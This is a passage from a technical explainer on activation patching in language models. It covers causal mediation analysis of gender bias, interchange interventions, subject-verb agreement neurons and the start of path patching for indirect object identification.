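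In medicine, nobody can observe the same patient both with and without a drug, so researchers need extra assumptions to estimate these effects. Vig and colleagues point out that a trained network doesn't have this problem, because researchers can run it on the same prompt as often as necessary, with any change to its activations.

### From *nurse* to *man*

In their version, the text of the prompt takes the place of the drug, a component of the network takes the place of the aspirin, and the model's prediction is the outcome. Their worked example is the prompt *The nurse said that*, after which the model gives *she* a probability of 22.4% and *he* 3.1%. They measure bias by dividing the probability of the word that goes against the stereotype by the probability of the word that fits it:

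y(u) = P(anti-stereotypical word | u) / P(stereotypical word | u)

For this prompt, y is 3.1/22.4, or about 0.14. A value of 1 would mean no bias. When they replace *nurse* with *man*, the probability of *he* rises to 31.5% and that of *she* falls to 2.4%, so y is about 13.1. The total effect is the proportional change:

13.1 / 0.14 − 1 ≈ 92.6

The total effect of 92.6 depends on rounding, and calculating it directly from the percentages gives about 93.8. Vig and colleagues chose a proportional change over Pearl's plain difference because y varies widely between prompts. The logarithm of y is the logit difference between *he* and *she*. A total effect of 92.6 means y became 93.6 times as large, so the logit difference rose by ln 93.6, or about 4.5.

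The prompts *The nurse said that* and *The man said that*, combined with the continuations *he* and *she*, form a grid like the one for *key* and *keys*. But all four combinations are grammatical, so researchers measure a shift in probability instead of scoring a correct answer. The prompts are also less closely matched than *boy* and *boys* because *man*, unlike *nurse*, does not name an occupation. An activation copied from *man* may therefore carry information about more than gender.

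To measure the indirect effect of one neuron, the researchers proceed as follows:

1. They run the model on *The man said that* and save the neuron's activation at *man*.
2. They run it on *The nurse said that* and, at *nurse*, overwrite the same neuron with the saved value.
3. They let the rest of the computation continue and read off the new probabilities of *he* and *she*.
4. They divide the new ratio by the original 0.14 and subtract 1.

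If the ratio rose from 0.14 to 0.21, for example, the neuron's indirect effect would be 0.5. A neuron here is one number in the vector that represents a word at a given layer, not a unit inside a feedforward block.

For the direct effect, they copy in the opposite direction. The model reads *man*, but the neuron keeps the value it had for *nurse*, so any change in the prediction must have reached the output by another route. Let *z* be the neuron and let y(u; z(v)) be the ratio on prompt u when *z* has its value from prompt v. With the prompts shortened to *nurse* and *man*, the definitions are

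- total effect = y(man) / y(nurse) − 1
- direct effect = y(man; z(nurse)) / y(nurse) − 1
- indirect effect = y(nurse; z(man)) / y(nurse) − 1

They average each of these over all the prompts.

To study attention heads, they used longer prompts such as *The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she*. The continuation *was caring* makes sense if *she* refers to the nurse, and *was screaming* makes sense if it refers to the farmer. The altered prompt ends in *he* instead of *she*, and y is the probability of *was screaming* divided by that of *was caring*. They ran the model on the altered prompt and saved the weights that one head assigned to the words when updating the final position. They then ran the model on the original prompt with that head's weights replaced by the saved ones. This changes how much the head takes from each word, but not the information available at that word.

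### A few heads and neurons

Vig and colleagues tested five versions of GPT-2. The table shows the total effects for the short and long prompts. The last column gives the sum of all the neurons' indirect effects on the short prompts, with each neuron's effect measured separately.

| Version of GPT-2 | Parameters (millions) | Total effect, long prompts | Total effect, short prompts | Sum of single-neuron effects |
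|---|---|---|---|---|
| distilled | 82 | 0.12 | 131 | 6.8 |
| small | 117 | 0.25 | 112 | 4.0 |
| medium | 345 | 0.77 | 116 | 3.5 |
| large | 774 | 0.75 | 97 | 2.1 |
| extra-large | 1,558 | 1.05 | 225 | 2.9 |

A copy of the small model with random weights had total effects of only 0.07 and 0.12, so the bias comes from training. On the long prompts, the effect mostly grew with model size.

The effects were concentrated in a small part of the network. The small model has 144 attention heads, and copying the weights of only 10 had as much effect as copying those of all 144. The first six heads the search selected were all in layers 4 and 5, near the middle of the network. A head in one of these layers attended directly to the stereotypical noun, *nurse* in the example. Vig had already linked this head to pronouns in 2019 by inspecting its attention patterns.

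Many of the 134 heads outside these 10 reduced the effect, so a few heads that all increase it can match the total for all 144. The researchers had also filtered the long prompts, dropping those with a negative total effect and then the lowest quarter of the rest. For the small model, this left 87 of 160 prompts in the main set and raised the average total effect from 0.12 to 0.25.

On the short prompts, swapping the activations of 4% of the small model's neurons matched the effect of swapping all of them. More than half of these neurons were in the word vectors at the input or in the first layer. This follows partly from the experiment's design, because the neurons belong to the word that changes. Overwriting the whole input vector of *nurse* with that of *man* is the same as changing the word.

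In the small model, the single-neuron effects add up to 4.0, but copying all the neurons at once has an effect of 112. Vig and colleagues conclude that the neurons amplify one another. But the proportional scale could produce such a gap on its own. Suppose each of 100 neurons multiplies the ratio of *he* to *she* by 1.047, whatever the others do. Each neuron then has an indirect effect of 0.047, and these effects sum to 4.7, but together the neurons make the ratio about 99 times as large, an effect of 98. Measured in logits, the same contributions would add up with no amplification.

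The researchers repeated some of their analyses with three other measures of bias. The overall patterns stayed the same, although the effects were less concentrated in absolute terms. Two other left-to-right models, Transformer-XL and XLNet, also had a few heads with much larger effects than the rest. Continuations of several words are harder to score in BERT-like models, which fill gaps in text, and the results for these models depended on the scoring method.

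A shorter version of the study, *Investigating Gender Bias in Language Models Using Causal Mediation Analysis*, appeared at the NeurIPS conference in 2020. Other researchers applied the method to GLIP, a model that takes both text and images, in *Images Speak Louder than Words* (2024). Their altered inputs include text with *man* or *woman* changed to *person* and images with the person masked out.

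### Where the prompts came from

The prompts came from research on gender bias. Vig and colleagues made the short ones by extending a list of templates by Lu, Mardziel and others and filling the templates with occupations that Bolukbasi and colleagues had used in 2016 to study bias in word vectors. The 17 templates and 169 occupations produced 2,873 prompts. The long prompts came from Winobias and Winogender, two collections from 2018 built to test whether systems rely on stereotypes when working out whom a pronoun refers to.

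Lu and Mardziel had also traced number agreement through an LSTM, but Vig and colleagues cite only their work on gender bias. The longer paper's reference list does not include the Wikipedia test of Linzen and colleagues, the nonsense sentences of Gulordava and colleagues, the Marvin and Linzen suite, BLiMP or SyntaxGym. Only SyntaxGym was too recent for its absence to mean much. The closest entry is a 2017 paper by Sennrich that uses contrasting pairs of translations to test how grammatical machine translation is. Vig and colleagues mention it as one of several examples of testing models on specially chosen sentences.

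They do cite Giulianelli and colleagues, who had shifted an LSTM's activations towards the correct grammatical number. They list the study among earlier causal experiments on language models and return to it at the end as a possible model for correcting bias. They therefore drew on agreement research through an experiment on a network's activations rather than through the test sentences used in that research. They credit Pearl with the comparison of direct and indirect effects, which requires a second prompt.

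### Base, source and a hypothesis

In *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment*, Geiger, Richardson and Potts (2020) introduced a similar operation, which they called an interchange intervention, and used it to test a hypothesis about the steps a network goes through. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) explains the idea with a network that adds three numbers, *x*, *y* and *z*.

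One hypothesis is that the network first computes *x* + *y*, stores the result somewhere, and then adds *z*. A small program with a variable S for the intermediate sum can represent this hypothesis. The program is a high-level causal model because it specifies how changing S would affect the output. The researchers then have to guess the location L of the activations in the network that correspond to S.

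To test the guess, they choose two inputs. The base input is the one whose output they observe, and the source input supplies the replacement value. Let the base be (1, 2, 3) and the source (4, 5, 6). In the program, S is 9 for the source. Putting 9 in place of the base's own sum, and leaving *z* at 3, gives 12. The researchers then do the same in the network by copying the activations at L from the source run into the base run. If L plays the role of S, the network should also output 12. Other roles for L would lead to other outputs:

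| What the network uses L for | Output after the swap |
|---|---|
| nothing | 1 + 2 + 3 = 6 |
| *x* alone | 4 + 2 + 3 = 9 |
| *x* + *y* | 4 + 5 + 3 = 12 |
| the final sum | 4 + 5 + 6 = 15 |

One swap could give the right answer by luck, so the full test requires the equality to hold for every pair of base and source:

program(base, with S from the source) = network(base, with L from the source)

If this holds for every variable in the program, the program is a causal abstraction of the network. In practice, researchers don't know in advance where L is, so they have to search many locations.

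Geiger, Lu and colleagues also construct a network for which a classifier would be misleading. One unit always contains *x* + *y*, but its outgoing weight is zero. A classifier would recover the sum from this unit perfectly, even though swapping the unit's activation would not change the network's output.

### Swapping relations between words in BERT

The 2020 experiment used natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence, the premise, entails another, the hypothesis. *The three children are not holding plants* entails *The three children are not holding flowers*, because flowers are plants. Without *not*, the entailment is reversed. Geiger and colleagues built 2,678 examples like this, 1,202 of them with *not*. In each example, the two sentences differ in one noun, and the label is either "entailment" or "neutral".

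A BERT model trained on a standard inference dataset was right on 94% of the examples without *not* but only 2% of those with it, so it was ignoring the negation. After additional training on negated examples, it got 90% right on negated test examples with different nouns. The researchers then asked whether the model had learned the following procedure:

1. Determine whether the premise's noun is more specific or more general than the hypothesis's noun, and store this relation.
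2. If the sentences contain *not*, reverse the relation.
3. Answer "entailment" if the relation now runs from specific to general, and "neutral" otherwise.

The stored relation corresponds to S in the arithmetic example. Suppose the base is a negated example with *trees* in the premise and *elms* in the hypothesis. The relation between the nouns is general-to-specific, but *not* reverses it, so the answer is "entailment". In the source, the nouns are *pugs* and *dogs*, and the relation is specific-to-general. If the vector copied from the source contains the stored relation, the base's *not* will reverse it to general-to-specific, and the answer should change to "neutral". If the base and source have the same relation, the swap should not change the answer.

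The researchers considered 36 locations, covering 12 layers at each of three positions: the two nouns and a special marker at the start of the input. Simple classifiers could recover the relation with high accuracy at 34 of these locations, so they did little to narrow the search. Based on trial swaps, the researchers chose layer 3 at the hypothesis's noun and swapped vectors there between every pair of examples, about 7 million swaps in all.

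BERT did not follow the procedure across the whole collection, so Geiger and colleagues looked for groups of examples within which every swap, in both directions, gave the predicted answer. They found four, with 98, 63, 47 and 37 examples, which together make up 9% of the collection. They calculate that if swaps had random effects, the expected number of such groups with more than 20 examples would be below 10⁻⁸. This comparison is weak because it treats swaps as independent, and examples with related nouns are likely to behave alike. The 98 examples in the largest group contain only 13 of the collection's 69 more specific nouns.

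The 9% could also be too low, because the researchers tested all pairs at only one location, assumed that BERT stores the relation in the same place for every example, and used a quick search that could miss larger groups. They conclude that BERT "at least partially" implements the procedure, which fits the evidence if the emphasis is on "partially".

The 2021 study applied the method to harder, artificial sentences with several quantifiers. For example, *every baker eats no bread* contradicts *no angry baker eats no bread*. The high-level model was a tree that computes the relation between matching words in the two sentences, then between matching phrases, and finally between the whole sentences. BERT got 88% of the test examples right and an LSTM 46%. The swaps revealed parts of the tree's structure in BERT but none in the LSTM.

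*Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) describes one of these parts. BERT had only partly learned to represent the relation between matching phrases such as *stale bread* and *bread*. The paper proposed using interchange interventions in training to teach a network to represent the relation fully. In *Causal Abstraction* (2025), Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues offered the theory as a foundation for mechanistic interpretability, the study of how networks compute their outputs.

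### Measuring an effect or testing a hypothesis

Mediation analysis and interchange interventions are both forms of activation patching. Mediation analysis gives every head or neuron a number without requiring a theory of what that component does, so it is suitable for searching a whole network. An interchange intervention requires the researcher to predict the output of each swap, and the results can prove the prediction wrong.

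The same swap can therefore succeed by one standard and fail by the other. Suppose copying a component from *The man said that* raises the ratio of *he* to *she* after *The nurse said that* from 0.14 to 0.5. The indirect effect is about 2.6, which is large for a single component. But *she* is still twice as probable as *he*, so a test that only checks which word is more probable would show no change.

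However, a large indirect effect does not show what the component represents. It might represent the noun's gender or something else that distinguishes *man* from *nurse*. To test whether it represents gender, one would also copy the component's activation from prompts about other women and check that the prediction stays the same. Interchange interventions include such swaps because every example serves as a source for every other, but the main experiment of Vig and colleagues has no equivalent.

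Mediation analysis also requires matched prompts, while interchange interventions don't. Mediation analysis defines the effect by the change from one prompt to the other, so the prompts have to match in everything else for the result to be about gender. In the interchange experiments, the inputs (1, 2, 3) and (4, 5, 6) have no number in common, and most of the 7 million swaps in BERT were between unrelated sentences. The two sentences within each inference example do form a minimal pair, but BERT takes them together as a single input, and the researchers swapped activations between examples.

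The 2020 paper by Geiger and colleagues does not cite the syntactic test suites. It cites Vig and colleagues and, as they do, cites Giulianelli and colleagues as an earlier intervention. A direct link to the suites came later, when Christopher Potts, who worked on both the 2020 and 2021 papers, wrote *CausalGym* with Arora and Jurafsky. That study turned grammaticality tests into prompt pairs.

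## Changing the subject's number to trace agreement in transformers, 2021 to 2022

A 2021 study by Finlayson and colleagues brought together researchers who had tested models on agreement and researchers who had swapped activations. Its co-authors included Tal Linzen, who had been testing LSTMs on agreement since 2016, and Sebastian Gehrmann, Stuart Shieber and Yonatan Belinkov, who had developed the mediation method with Vig for the gender-bias study. The paper begins with targeted syntactic evaluation and a sentence about a key and some cabinets, then examines which parts of a transformer produce the correct verb. It uses sentences from agreement research as prompts for activation patching.

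### Six structures and one swap

Finlayson and colleagues started with the templates and vocabulary of Lakretz and colleagues and added more words and new templates for relative clauses. They then drew 300 prompts at random for each of six structures.

| Structure | Example (correct / incorrect verb) |
|---|---|
| Simple agreement | *The athlete confuses / confuse* |
| Within an object relative clause | *The friend (that) the lawyers like / likes* |
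| Across one adverb | *The kids gently admire / admires* |
| Across two adverbs | *The father openly and deliberately avoids / avoid* |
| Across a prepositional phrase | *The mother behind the cars approves / approve* |
| Across an object relative clause | *The farmer (that) the parents love confuses / confuse* |

The phrases *openly and deliberately* and *behind the cars* are both three words long, so comparing them separates the effect of distance from the effect of a second noun.

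The researchers changed each prompt with an operation they call swap-number, which makes a singular subject plural or a plural one singular (*author* becomes *authors*, for example) and leaves the other words alone. They ran the prompts on five sizes of GPT-2, from the distilled version to the extra-large one, and on Transformer-XL and XLNet.

### Two comparisons in one number

The total effect is the proportional change in the ratio of two continuations' probabilities when the prompt changes. For agreement, the continuations are the singular and plural forms of a verb. The probabilities below are invented.

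| Context | *laughs* | *laugh* | Correct form ÷ incorrect form |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The author* | 2.0% | 0.1% | 20 |
| *The authors* | 0.1% | 3.0% | 30 |

Each row is a grammaticality comparison of the kind Marvin and Linzen made. The two contexts together form a prompt pair.

To calculate the total effect, start with *The author* and divide the probability of the incorrect verb by that of the correct one:

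y(*The author*) = P(*laugh* | *The author*) / P(*laughs* | *The author*) = 0.1 / 2.0 = 1/20

Now swap the subject's number and keep the same two verbs in the same order. *Laugh* is now the correct form, so the ratio should be large:

y(*The authors*) = P(*laugh* | *The authors*) / P(*laughs* | *The authors*) = 3.0 / 0.1 = 30

The total effect is the second ratio divided by the first, minus 1. Dividing by 1/20 is the same as multiplying by 20, so

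total effect + 1 = [P(*laughs* | *The author*) / P(*laugh* | *The author*)] × [P(*laugh* | *The authors*) / P(*laughs* | *The authors*)]

With the invented numbers, this is 20 × 30 = 600, and the total effect is 599. Starting from the plural prompt gives the same result.

Logarithms turn the product into a sum: ln 600 = ln 20 + ln 30, or about 6.4 = 3.0 + 3.4. The logit difference between *laughs* and *laugh* is +3.0 after *The author* and −3.4 after *The authors*. Changing the subject's number therefore shifts the logit difference by 6.4, the sum of the two grammaticality margins.

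A general preference for one verb form does not affect this product. Suppose the model made *laugh* three times as probable relative to *laughs* in both contexts. The first ratio would fall from 20 to about 6.7, the second would rise from 30 to 90, and the product would still be 600. The total effect measures only how much the choice of verb depends on the subject, which the right-or-wrong counts of 2018 could not show.

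The total effect does not measure accuracy, however. Ratios of 0.5 and 1,200 also give a total effect of 599, but a model with those ratios would choose the wrong verb after *The author*. For this reason, Finlayson and colleagues also reported each row's ratio separately, calling it the grammaticality margin.

### How far the subject moves the verb

When the subject came right before the verb, the average total effect in GPT-2 was between 1,000 and 5,000, depending on model size. The effects in the gender-bias study had been below 250. The difference is unsurprising, since GPT-2 learned to predict text that mostly follows the rules of agreement. The models had total effects close to zero when their weights were random.

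If the singular and plural prompts contributed equally, a total effect of 1,000 would mean that the correct verb was about 32 times as probable as the incorrect one, and 5,000 would mean about 71 times. These conversions are rough because the published figures are averages of a proportional measure, and a few extreme prompts can dominate such an average. For example, total effects of 99 and 9,999 have a mean of 5,049, but averaging their logarithms and converting back gives about 1,000.

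Total effects did not increase with model size. Finlayson and colleagues had expected them to, because larger models choose the correct verb more often, but a model can be right on more prompts without favoring the correct verb by a wider margin.

Adverbs raised the total effect, especially in the two smallest models. The researchers suggest that an adverb signals an upcoming verb. Both forms of the verb became more probable after an adverb, especially the correct one. The ambiguity that Newman and colleagues noticed in *The officer experience* may also contribute, since *experience* can no longer be a noun after *The officer gently*.

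Prepositional phrases and relative clauses between the subject and the verb lowered the total effect. Three words of adverbs did not, so the second noun matters more than the distance. Whether that noun was singular or plural made little difference in a prepositional phrase, but in a relative clause, total effects were higher when it was singular.

GPT-2 Medium's grammaticality margins were larger for plural subjects than for singular ones in every structure, whatever the attractor's number. Finlayson and colleagues suggest that the plural verb may be GPT-2's default and cite Jumelet and colleagues for a similar default in LSTMs. However, the default in that LSTM was the singular. The plural form of an English verb is also its bare form, which has other uses, so a general preference for it would be unsurprising. Such a preference would widen the margin for plural subjects and narrow it for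 singular ones without changing the total effect.

### Effects layer by layer

To find where the subject's number affects the verb, the researchers measured each neuron's indirect effect, as Vig and colleagues had. For example, they copied a neuron's activation from *The authors* into a run on *The author* and measured the change in the ratio of *laugh* to *laughs*. They then averaged the effects of the strongest 5% of neurons in each layer, about 51 of 1,024 in GPT-2 Medium.

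In GPT-2, the effects kept growing towards the top layer when the subject was right before the verb. When anything came between them, even one adverb, the effects peaked at the word vectors and again in the upper-middle layers, then dropped to zero at the top. Transformer-XL behaved similarly. Finlayson and colleagues conclude that both models use two mechanisms for agreement, one of which is active only when the subject and verb are adjacent.

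Part of the difference may come from where they swapped the neurons. They do not say at which word they did this, but they follow Vig and colleagues, who swapped neurons at the word that changes, which here is the subject. In *The author*, the subject is the last word, so the model computes its prediction from the subject's vector, and a swap in the top layer acts directly on the logits. In *The author gently*, the model computes its prediction from the vector at *gently*. Information from *author* can reach that vector only through attention heads in a later layer, and there are no layers after the top one. A swap at *author* in the top layer therefore cannot affect the prediction, whatever the model has learned about grammar. One adverb is enough to cause this, which matches the results.

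In XLNet, all the structures gave roughly the same pattern, with effects that fell to zero in the last layer. The researchers conjecture that XLNet doesn't develop separate mechanisms for short and long distances because it learns by predicting the words of a sentence in many different orders. The position of the swap could also explain the result, since XLNet computes its prediction at the position of the missing word, never at the subject, and one would therefore expect only the second pattern.

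The patterns still reflect what the models learned. In a copy of GPT-2 with random weights, the effects were tiny and stayed near zero in the layers above the word vectors, so the peak in the upper-middle layers comes from training. In larger models, the strongest effects in each layer were smaller and the peaks were spread over more layers.

### Shared neurons

Two structures can have the same layer pattern and still depend on different neurons. Finlayson and colleagues therefore selected the strongest 5% of neurons in each layer for every structure and counted how many neurons each pair of structures shared. Two random selections of this size would share about 5% of their neurons.

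They compared the overlaps with a table of the structures' grammatical similarity, based on seven features such as the distance between subject and verb, whether there is a relative clause, and whether the attractor is singular or plural. The match was closest in layer 21 of GPT-2 Medium's 24 layers, where similar structures tended to share more neurons. Transformer-XL had more overlap in general. XLNet had less overlap and a less clear match, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that it uses one mechanism for all the structures.

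The researchers report a match with human intuitions, but they used their own intuitions and did not ask other people to rate the structures. They also gave distance more weight after a first version of the table made some structures look too similar, and they show each model's best layer. It is safer to conclude that structures share some of their neurons, in varying amounts. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units within large language models* (2025) extends the idea of shared units from different sentence structures to different kinds of agreement.

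### No clear result for attention heads

The subject's number must reach the place where the model predicts the verb, and in a transformer only attention heads can move it there. Yet when Finlayson and colleagues swapped the heads of GPT-2 Small, they found no consistent effect. For most structures, about as many heads had negative effects as positive ones, and the effects added up to nearly zero. They suspect the effects may be noise.

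The method may explain this. Vig and colleagues had copied only a head's attention weights, not the information it moves. If Finlayson and colleagues did the same, the weights they copied should hardly differ between the two prompts. In both *The author near the senators* and *The authors near the senators*, a head that finds the subject has to attend to the second word, and the difference is in the information it moves from there. Setting heads to zero gave more consistent results. One head in the lowest layer mattered in every structure, and it always attended to the second word of the prompt, which is the subject in most of these prompts. The researchers took this as a sign that the head responds to position rather than grammar.

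A recent experiment on a different model supports this explanation. Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, used prompts such as *The key to the cabinet* and *The keys to the cabinet* on pythia-1b, an open model with 128 attention heads. They swapped everything a head computes at the last word rather than its weights alone, and measured how far the prediction moved towards that of the other prompt:

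sufficiency = (G_b − G_swap) / (G_b − G_s)

Each G is an average log ratio of *is* to *are* or a similar pair of verbs. G_b is the value on the original prompts, G_s on their counterparts, and G_swap on the original prompts after the swap. The denominator is the logarithm of the total effect plus 1, averaged over the prompts. It was 3.48 + 3.48 = 6.96, equivalent to a total effect of about 1,050. Swapping one head in layer 13 took G from 3.48 to −1.25, 68% of the way to G_s, which turned the average preference from the original verb to the other one.

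### Agreement in five languages

Aaron Mueller, who shared first authorship of the 2021 paper with Finlayson, then extended the experiment to other languages with Xia and Linzen. *Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Neurons in Multilingual Language Models* (2022) translated the prompts into French, German, Dutch and Finnish, and tested XGLM, a multilingual model that reads from left to right; multilingual BERT; and a separate BERT-like model for each language. The BERT models had to fill a gap, as in Goldberg's test, for example in *The doctor near the cars ___ it*.

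The method required every subject and both forms of every verb to be single tokens, which in a multilingual model limits the prompts to common words in languages with a lot of training text. The team used up to 200 sentences per structure and wrote a second set with shorter words, such as *cats* and *see*, to get enough sentences.

In each language, simple agreement again had a different layer pattern from agreement at a distance. The explanation by position cannot account for this difference in BERT, because BERT always predicts the verb at the gap, never at the subject. Mueller and colleagues leave open whether the models have two mechanisms or one mechanism whose result they use in different ways.

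They also checked whether the neurons respond to grammar or merely to words that often occur together. Using pairs such as *police officer* and *coaxial cable*, they replaced *police* with *coaxial* and measured each neuron's effect on the ratio of *officer* to *cable*. The 30 neurons with the largest effects had almost no overlap with the 30 most important for agreement. The result was the same for typical noun-adjective combinations, such as *apple* and *red*.

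Different structures within one language shared many of their top 30 agreement neurons. In multilingual BERT, which has 9,984 neurons, two random sets of 30 have only a 9% chance of sharing any. Overlap was much lower across languages, though still above chance for all structures in XGLM. In multilingual BERT it was mostly not above chance. The original words and the shorter ones also did not share all of their top neurons, even though the grammar was identical, so some of these neurons probably respond to particular words as well as to number.

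### Swapping groups of neurons

The 2021 study had swapped neurons only one at a time. Mueller and colleagues ranked the neurons by their individual effects and swapped larger and larger groups, starting with the highest-ranked, until they had swapped all of them. Swapping every neuron is equivalent to changing the prompt, so its effect equals the total effect. These are their results for simple agreement in English.

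| Model | Neurons needed to match the total effect | Neurons at which the effect was largest |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 1.0% | 5.8% |
| Multilingual BERT | 1.0% | 8.7% |
| GPT-2 Medium | 17.5% | 25.0% |
| XGLM | 4.5% | 16.5% |

The team added neurons to the BERT models about 1% at a time, so an entry of 1.0% means the first group was enough to match the total effect. The total effects in these models were often about a hundred times smaller than in the left-to-right models, which makes them easier to match. In XGLM, agreement across a singular relative clause looked different from simple agreement. Nearly every group of neurons added for the relative clause raised the effect, so the information seems to be spread over most of the network.

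In multilingual BERT, the total effect for simple agreement was close to zero, but swapping a well-chosen group of neurons had an effect of about 340. Swapping the remaining neurons as well cancelled this effect. Many neurons had small effects in the opposite direction, which together outweighed the large effects of a few.

For example, suppose each of ten neurons doubles the ratio of *laugh* to *laughs* when someone swaps in its value from the plural prompt. Together they multiply the ratio by 1,024. If another hundred neurons each multiply it by 0.933, the ratio returns almost to its starting value. The total effect is then close to zero, but the ten neurons have a joint effect of 1,023.

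Mueller and colleagues conclude that tests of a model's output may underestimate how sensitive it is to syntax. This is right if sensitivity means that some neurons respond strongly to the subject's number. It does not follow that the model can make verbs agree better than its output suggests, because the output depends on all its neurons. Choosing neurons for their positive effects also makes the group's effect more likely to peak above the total effect, since neurons with opposing effects are added last.

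### What one neuron at a time can miss

The ranking came from swapping one neuron at a time, which can miss neurons that share a function, for example when they are redundant. Suppose two neurons both signal a plural subject, and either one is enough for the next layer to produce *laugh*. In a run on *The authors*, replacing either neuron with its value from *The author* changes nothing, because the other still carries the signal, but replacing both changes the verb. Mueller and colleagues note that a complex function such as agreement is likely to depend on sets of neurons, so studying individual ones can give too simple a picture.

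Nor can researchers simply test every set. The LSTM of Gulordava and colleagues has 1,300 units, from which one can choose about 118 billion different groups of four. De Cao, Schmid and colleagues (2021), in *Sparse Interventions in Language Models with Differentiable Masking*, had a program learn which units to change. For each unit, it learned whether to leave the activation alone or replace it, and with what value:

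new activation = (1 − *m*) × old activation + *m* × *b*

Here *m* is 0 or 1, and *b* is the learned replacement. Training makes the other form of the verb more probable and penalises each unit with *m* = 1. A yes-or-no choice has no gradient, so training uses a smooth approximation of it.

The researchers reversed the choice of verb in about 89% of the sentences by changing only five units at the subject. When they applied the same change at every word up to the verb, three or four units were enough for 99%. These units included 776 and 988, which Lakretz and colleagues had found by removing units one by one, and others that the earlier search had missed.

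De Cao and colleagues say that their search for groups of neurons builds on tests that compare a grammatical sentence with its ungrammatical counterpart. They cite Linzen and colleagues for scoring this comparison at a single word. They took their agreement sentences from Lakretz and colleagues and their gender-bias sentences from Vig and colleagues. But they learned the replacement values instead of copying them from a second sentence, so their method was not activation patching.

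Another difficulty is that the network may store number as a direction, a pattern of small changes across many neurons, rather than in individual neurons. Hao (2023), in *Verb Conjugation in Transformers Is Determined by Linear Encodings of Subject Number*, found such a direction in BERT, and moving the activations along it changed the model's accuracy on verbs in predictable ways. The encoding starts at the subject and has moved to the verb's position by the last layer, so swaps at the subject alone would miss it once it leaves that position.

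The results also depend on what one counts as a neuron. The studies of 2021 and 2022 counted each number in a layer's vector for a word. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared possible units in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, using prompts such as *The parents* and *The parent*. For each kind of unit, they looked for the smallest set that preserved the choice of verb when they replaced all other units of that kind with their averages. Sets of neurons inside the feedforward blocks were about 100 times smaller than sets of the numbers that these blocks output. They think this is because the network applies a non-linear function to each inner neuron separately, which favors keeping distinct information in distinct neurons. With a better method of ranking the neurons, about 200 inner neurons were enough to preserve the choice of verb almost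 perfectly.

Yao and colleagues needed even fewer in pythia-1b, where their final circuit has 18 such neurons and the head in layer 13. Ten neurons at the subject respond to plural nouns, the head carries the number to the last word, and eight neurons there affect the form of the verb. Swapping all of them at once moved the prediction 83% of the way to the other prompt's. The researchers picked some candidates by hand and do not claim the circuit is complete, since another head and neurons at the preposition also carry number. But the circuit also worked on sentence types they had not used to find it. The same swap moved the prediction 89% of the way when a subject relative clause separated the subject from the verb, and 82% of the way in 80 sentences based on Wikipedia text.

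## Indirect object identification and its paired prompts, 2022

Finlayson and colleagues took their prompts from agreement research, but the best-known patching study of 2022, *Interpretability in the Wild* by Wang, Variengien and colleagues, used a different task. Wang and colleagues studied how GPT-2 small completes *When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to*. The sensible next word is *Mary*, and they wanted to explain the model's preference for it in terms of individual attention heads. They called the task indirect object identification, or IOI, because *Mary* would be the indirect object of *gave*.

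### Fifteen templates

In each prompt, one name occurs once (*Mary*) and another twice (*John*). The researchers wrote 15 templates with this pattern. In most of them, two people go somewhere or do something together and one gives the other an object. In a few, the two have a long argument and one says something to the other. A program filled the templates at random from a list of 100 English first names and short lists of places and objects, so some prompts describe unlikely events, such as one person giving another a bone at school.

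They used each template with the first two names in both orders, *Mary and John* and *John and Mary*. Otherwise, a model could have got every prompt right by, say, always repeating the first name in the text. The four combinations of singular and plural in Marvin and Linzen's suite guard against shortcuts in the same way.

The measure is the logit difference between the two names, which is logit(*Mary*) − logit(*John*) in the example. It averaged 3.56, so the right name was typically about 35 times as probable as the wrong one. The right name was the more probable of the two in 99.3% of the prompts. As in the agreement tests, the measure compares only two candidates. The right name's average probability was 49%, so about half of the probability went to other words.

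The average also hides differences between names. *GPT-2 sometimes fails at IOI*, a later forum post, describes a run on all 9 million prompts that fit one order of the templates. The model failed for a noticeable share of the names, including *Lisa*. The accuracy of Marvin and Linzen's LSTM had similarly varied from verb to verb.

### Three unrelated names

To find out which heads matter, the researchers needed a substitute for a head's output. They made a second set of prompts by replacing the three names with three unrelated ones, as in *When Anna and Tom went to the store, Lisa gave a drink to*. They call this set ABC, after the pattern of the names.

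The new prompt doesn't repeat a name, so the model can't use repetition to rule anyone out, and *Anna* and *Tom* are equally good answers. Everything else stays the same, including the store, the drink, the sentence structure and the point where the sentence breaks off, just before the recipient. If patching in a head's output from an ABC prompt harms the model's performance on the original, it is probably because the head carried information about the names, not because the patch destroyed the sentence's grammar.

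For patching, the researchers copied activations from a single ABC prompt. For ablation, they replaced a head's output with its average over many ABC prompts, calculated separately for each template and position.

The separate averages are necessary because words with different roles occupy the same position in different templates. Compare these two:

- *Then, Mary and John went to the store. John gave a drink to*
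- *After Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to*

If we count punctuation marks, the eleventh token is *John* in the first prompt and *gave* in the second. An average over both would mix activations for a name with activations for a verb. Every name, place and object also had to be a single token, because a two-token name would shift all the later words by one position. Finlayson and colleagues had needed single tokens too, but to compare the probabilities of two verbs.

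The team arrived at this method after a mistake in an earlier version of the study. They had averaged over the original prompts, in which a name always occurs twice, and removing the heads that detect repeated names then seemed to do little harm. The average still contained the information that some name was repeated, though not that it was *John*, and later heads could use that information.

### Path patching

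Ordinary activation patching measures the total effect of changing one component. If replacing the output of an early head lowers the logit difference, the head may have acted on the logits directly or through heads in later layers. Wang and colleagues developed path patching to measure the effect along one route at a time.

A head weights earlier words by comparing a vector called the query, computed at the current position, with a vector called the key at each position it can draw on. It then multiplies vectors called values by those weights and adds up the results. One head can therefore influence another by changing its queries, keys or values, and the method relies on this.

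GPT-2 small has 12 layers of 12 heads each, and the researchers number both from 0, so 7.9 is head 9 in layer 7. Suppose we want to know whether head 7.9 affects the choice of name by changing the query of head 9.9. This takes four runs of the model:

1. Run the model on the ABC prompt and save the output of every head.
2. Run it on the original prompt and save the output of every head.
3. Run it on the original prompt again with 7.9 set to its ABC value and all other heads held at their original values. Record the query that 9.9 would compute under these conditions.
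4. Run it on the original prompt once more, replace only the query of 9.9 with the recorded one, let everything after it respond, and read off the logit difference.

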